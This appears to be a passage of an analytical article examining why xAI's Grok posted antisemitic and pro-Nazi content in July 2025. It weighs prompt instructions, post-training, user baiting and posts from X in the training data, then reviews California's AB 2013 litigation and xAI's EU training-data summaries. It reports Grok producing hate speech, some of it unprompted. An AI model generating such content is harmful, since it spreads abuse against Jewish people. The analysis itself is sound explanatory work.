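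A change in post-training fits the sudden start better, since Musk had just announced an update. The quick repair is also consistent with such a change, because a company can restore an earlier version of a model within hours. The main evidence against it is xAI's statement that the model was not at fault, but xAI had an interest in blaming code it had already removed rather than a model it was about to replace.

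The system prompt could also have caused the failures. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims after the incident. But xAI changed other things at about the same time, so the improvement doesn't show that this line was the cause. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a single prompt was unlikely to be responsible. A careful developer would suppress hate speech in post-training or with a separate filter, and Messing thought a change in pretraining or post-training would explain the posts better. However, he spoke before xAI published its apology, so he didn't know about the faulty code.

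Musk's explanation, that users baited Grok, can account for some of the posts. But users had been trying to provoke Grok long before 8 July, so baiting alone doesn't explain why they suddenly succeeded. Messing accepted that baiting played a part but doubted that it explained every pro-Nazi post. Engadget also describes some of the hateful posts as unprompted.

The explanation that best fits the timing is that Grok was responding to hostile posts in the thread under instructions to match their tone. This would also explain why the company froze the public account but left private chat running. If private chat had answered the same questions with the same abuse, the model itself would have been the more likely cause. No systematic comparison from that day seems to exist, and a lack of complaints about private chats is weak evidence because outsiders can't see them.

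If xAI's account is correct, X's moderation may still have contributed to the failure, but through retrieval rather than training. Grok could repeat extremist posts from a thread only because X had left them up.

### Did X's posts make Grok easier to set off?

Pretraining data can make a failure possible without triggering it. A model has to have learned antisemitic language before a hostile thread can prompt it to use that language. Messing told Engadget that a model pretrained on such content may imitate "the worst offenders on the internet".

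Messing also thought it plausible that Grok's training data had become more hateful. With less moderation, a platform's users may come to tolerate more hate, and their posts then make the next training corpus more hateful. But "without knowing what's in the training data, it's hard to say for sure". The timing at least allows for this explanation, since more than two years passed between Musk's purchase of Twitter and the release of Grok 3.

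Beacken and Becker are much more confident. They argue that Grok reflects the platform it was built for and repeats the hate speech that circulates there. But they also call its behaviour "engineered, not emergent", and cite the instructions in the system prompt. If xAI engineered the behaviour through a prompt, the training data matters less. Both arguments could hold if the prompt told Grok to fit in and Grok imitated posts on X, but these would again be posts that Grok read while answering, not text it was trained on. Beacken and Becker acknowledge that they have no access to the training data and say they don't need it to understand what went wrong, but they would need it to show that posts on X had changed the model.

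A model trained without any posts from X could still have learned these phrases, because C4 also contains white supremacist material. The important question is whether Grok would have resisted the hostile threads better if X had kept its old rules.

xAI could test this by training two models that differ only in their posts from X, and then running both with and without the faulty code. The failure rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

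| Posts from X in the training data | Without the faulty code | With the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Written under the old rules | 0.1 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Written under the new rules | 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |

In this example, faulty code triggers the failure. The looser rules raise the failure rate by 2 percentage points, but only when the code is faulty, so an ordinary test of the repaired chatbot would miss their effect. If both models failed equally often in the right-hand column, the rule change would have had no measurable effect on this failure. Only xAI has the posts, code and training recipe needed to run the experiment.

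### Tests of Grok over a longer period

A slant in a model's weights should persist, so repeated tests are better evidence about the effect of training data than one day's failures. In September 2025 the New York Times published a comparison of several versions of Grok, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. xAI had repeatedly edited the system prompt over the same period, and such quick shifts in Grok's answers fit new instructions or post-training better than a gradual change in X's posts.

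The Anti-Defamation League's AI index of January 2026 fits the training explanation better. The league rated six models on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. Grok came last with 21 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. The league ran its tests after xAI had removed the faulty code, so that code can't explain Grok's low score. Meta's Llama came second to last, so the two lowest-scoring models came from companies that own social networks. With only six models, that could easily be a coincidence, and the models also differ in their post-training.

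Grok has also contradicted Musk, which counts somewhat against the view that it simply reflects X under his ownership. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and accused Grok of parroting legacy media. On 13 July, days after the antisemitic posts, he complained in a post reproduced by Maginative that the internet held a vast mountain of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right, adding, "The right doesn’t write very much!"

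Musk was therefore also blaming the training data, but for the opposite slant. Such conflicts between Grok and its owner would be more surprising if posts from X dominated the training data. They suggest that news, reference works and other web text influence Grok's answers more than X's posts do on at least some factual questions. X's posts could still have an influence, since Grok could take its facts from one source and its tone from another.

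### California's disclosure law

To estimate the effect of a rule change, outsiders would need to know how much of Grok's training text comes from X. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company no points on any of its 20 questions about training data. One question covers the share of data from each kind of source, and its sample answer begins "Social media 40%". A similar answer from xAI would remove much of the guesswork about X's share.

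California tried to make developers publish more. Its law AB 2013, which it enacted in September 2024, has required summaries of training data since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with a few exceptions such as systems for national security. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must cover. They include:

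- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- when the developer collected the data and first used it

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. According to PPC Land, the complaint asks whether a developer could satisfy the law by naming "the Internet" as a source.

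xAI also published a disclosure "as a precaution", according to its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The disclosure lists public internet data, third-party data, data from users or contractors, and data xAI generated itself. It excludes user data for Grok 1 and gives the size of the datasets as trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. It doesn't mention X, and its only statement about processing is that xAI cleans, processes or modifies data to prepare it for training.

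xAI's motion supports part of the propagation claim. To show that its datasets are valuable secrets, the company argues that a model is only as good as its data, and that unique sources let a model respond in unique ways. This is premise 3 in general terms. It is a lawyer's argument about competitive value, though, and not a measurement of what posts from X do to Grok.

The company also argued that California was targeting models' training data to indirectly influence the viewpoints they express. Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the law to suggest this. He wrote that some people might use the summaries to avoid models whose training data they consider politically biased, but that consumers are entitled to do that.

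On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI while the case continues, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

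Rivals have complied without suing, but their summaries may not be much more useful here. OpenAI groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. Anthropic has also published a summary. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that a company could meet this standard without exposing its methods, for example by stating that it filters its data without describing the filter. That weakens xAI's trade secret claim, but it also means that a company can comply with the law and still leave out the details that matter most for studying moderation.

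In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summaries required by AB 2013 to ingredient labels. They defend the law partly by pointing out that researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset. But those researchers could examine the dataset itself, and the law doesn't require companies to allow that.

### What xAI told European regulators

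The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. xAI revealed more in the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July. The summary lists "social media posts" among the training text without naming a platform, but states that xAI leaves out data from X users who have opted out of training.

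The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "X social media posts" as part of the pretraining text. It also gives X as an example of the sites that may account for the largest share of the crawled training content. Five weeks later Grok's developer, by then called SpacexAI in its filings, updated the form for Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of the same model.

This directly confirms that posts from X were in the pretraining corpus of a recent Grok model. It settles only part of premise 2, because the form doesn't give X's share of the corpus. It also doesn't prove the same of the model that failed in July 2025, which xAI had trained at least a year earlier.

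The form's size categories are too broad to help much. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 entries and found six in the top category, more than 10 trillion text tokens. Those six included both Grok 4.5 and an open model with only 3 billion parameters. By the earlier rough estimate, X's users write about 1.5 trillion tokens a year, so a year of posts could make up at most about 15 per cent of Grok's text, and possibly far less. A rise of two percentage points in the toxic share of those posts would therefore raise the toxic share of the whole corpus by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and possibly by almost nothing.

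### Would the summaries reveal a rule change?

If X stopped removing a certain kind of insult and xAI trained its next model on the resulting posts, it could truthfully fill in both summaries almost exactly as before.

| What an outsider would need to know | xAI's California disclosure | Its updated EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the corpus contains posts from X | Not stated | Yes |
| X's share of the text | Not stated | Not stated |
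| When users wrote the posts | Not stated; xAI has collected data since March 2023 | Not stated; web crawling ran from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Whether the corpus keeps posts that X removed | Not stated | Not stated, though xAI screens for illegal content |
| How xAI filters hateful text | Not stated | "Filtered for quality and safety" |

Even with complete answers, researchers would know only how much the corpus changed, not how the change affected the model. To measure that effect, they would need a comparison model or enough access to train one. Hattingh suggests that companies could disclose some information to regulators instead of the public. A regulator could then ask for X's share, the dates of the posts and the filter's cut-offs without revealing them to xAI's competitors.

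The summaries are better for ruling out explanations, because they can include a cut-off date, like the one in Llama 4's model card. According to the EU form, the latest data behind Grok 4.5 and 4.6 dates from June 2026, but the company continuously refines the model on newer data. A rule change in July 2026 could therefore affect Grok through that later training, and neither summary would show whether it had.
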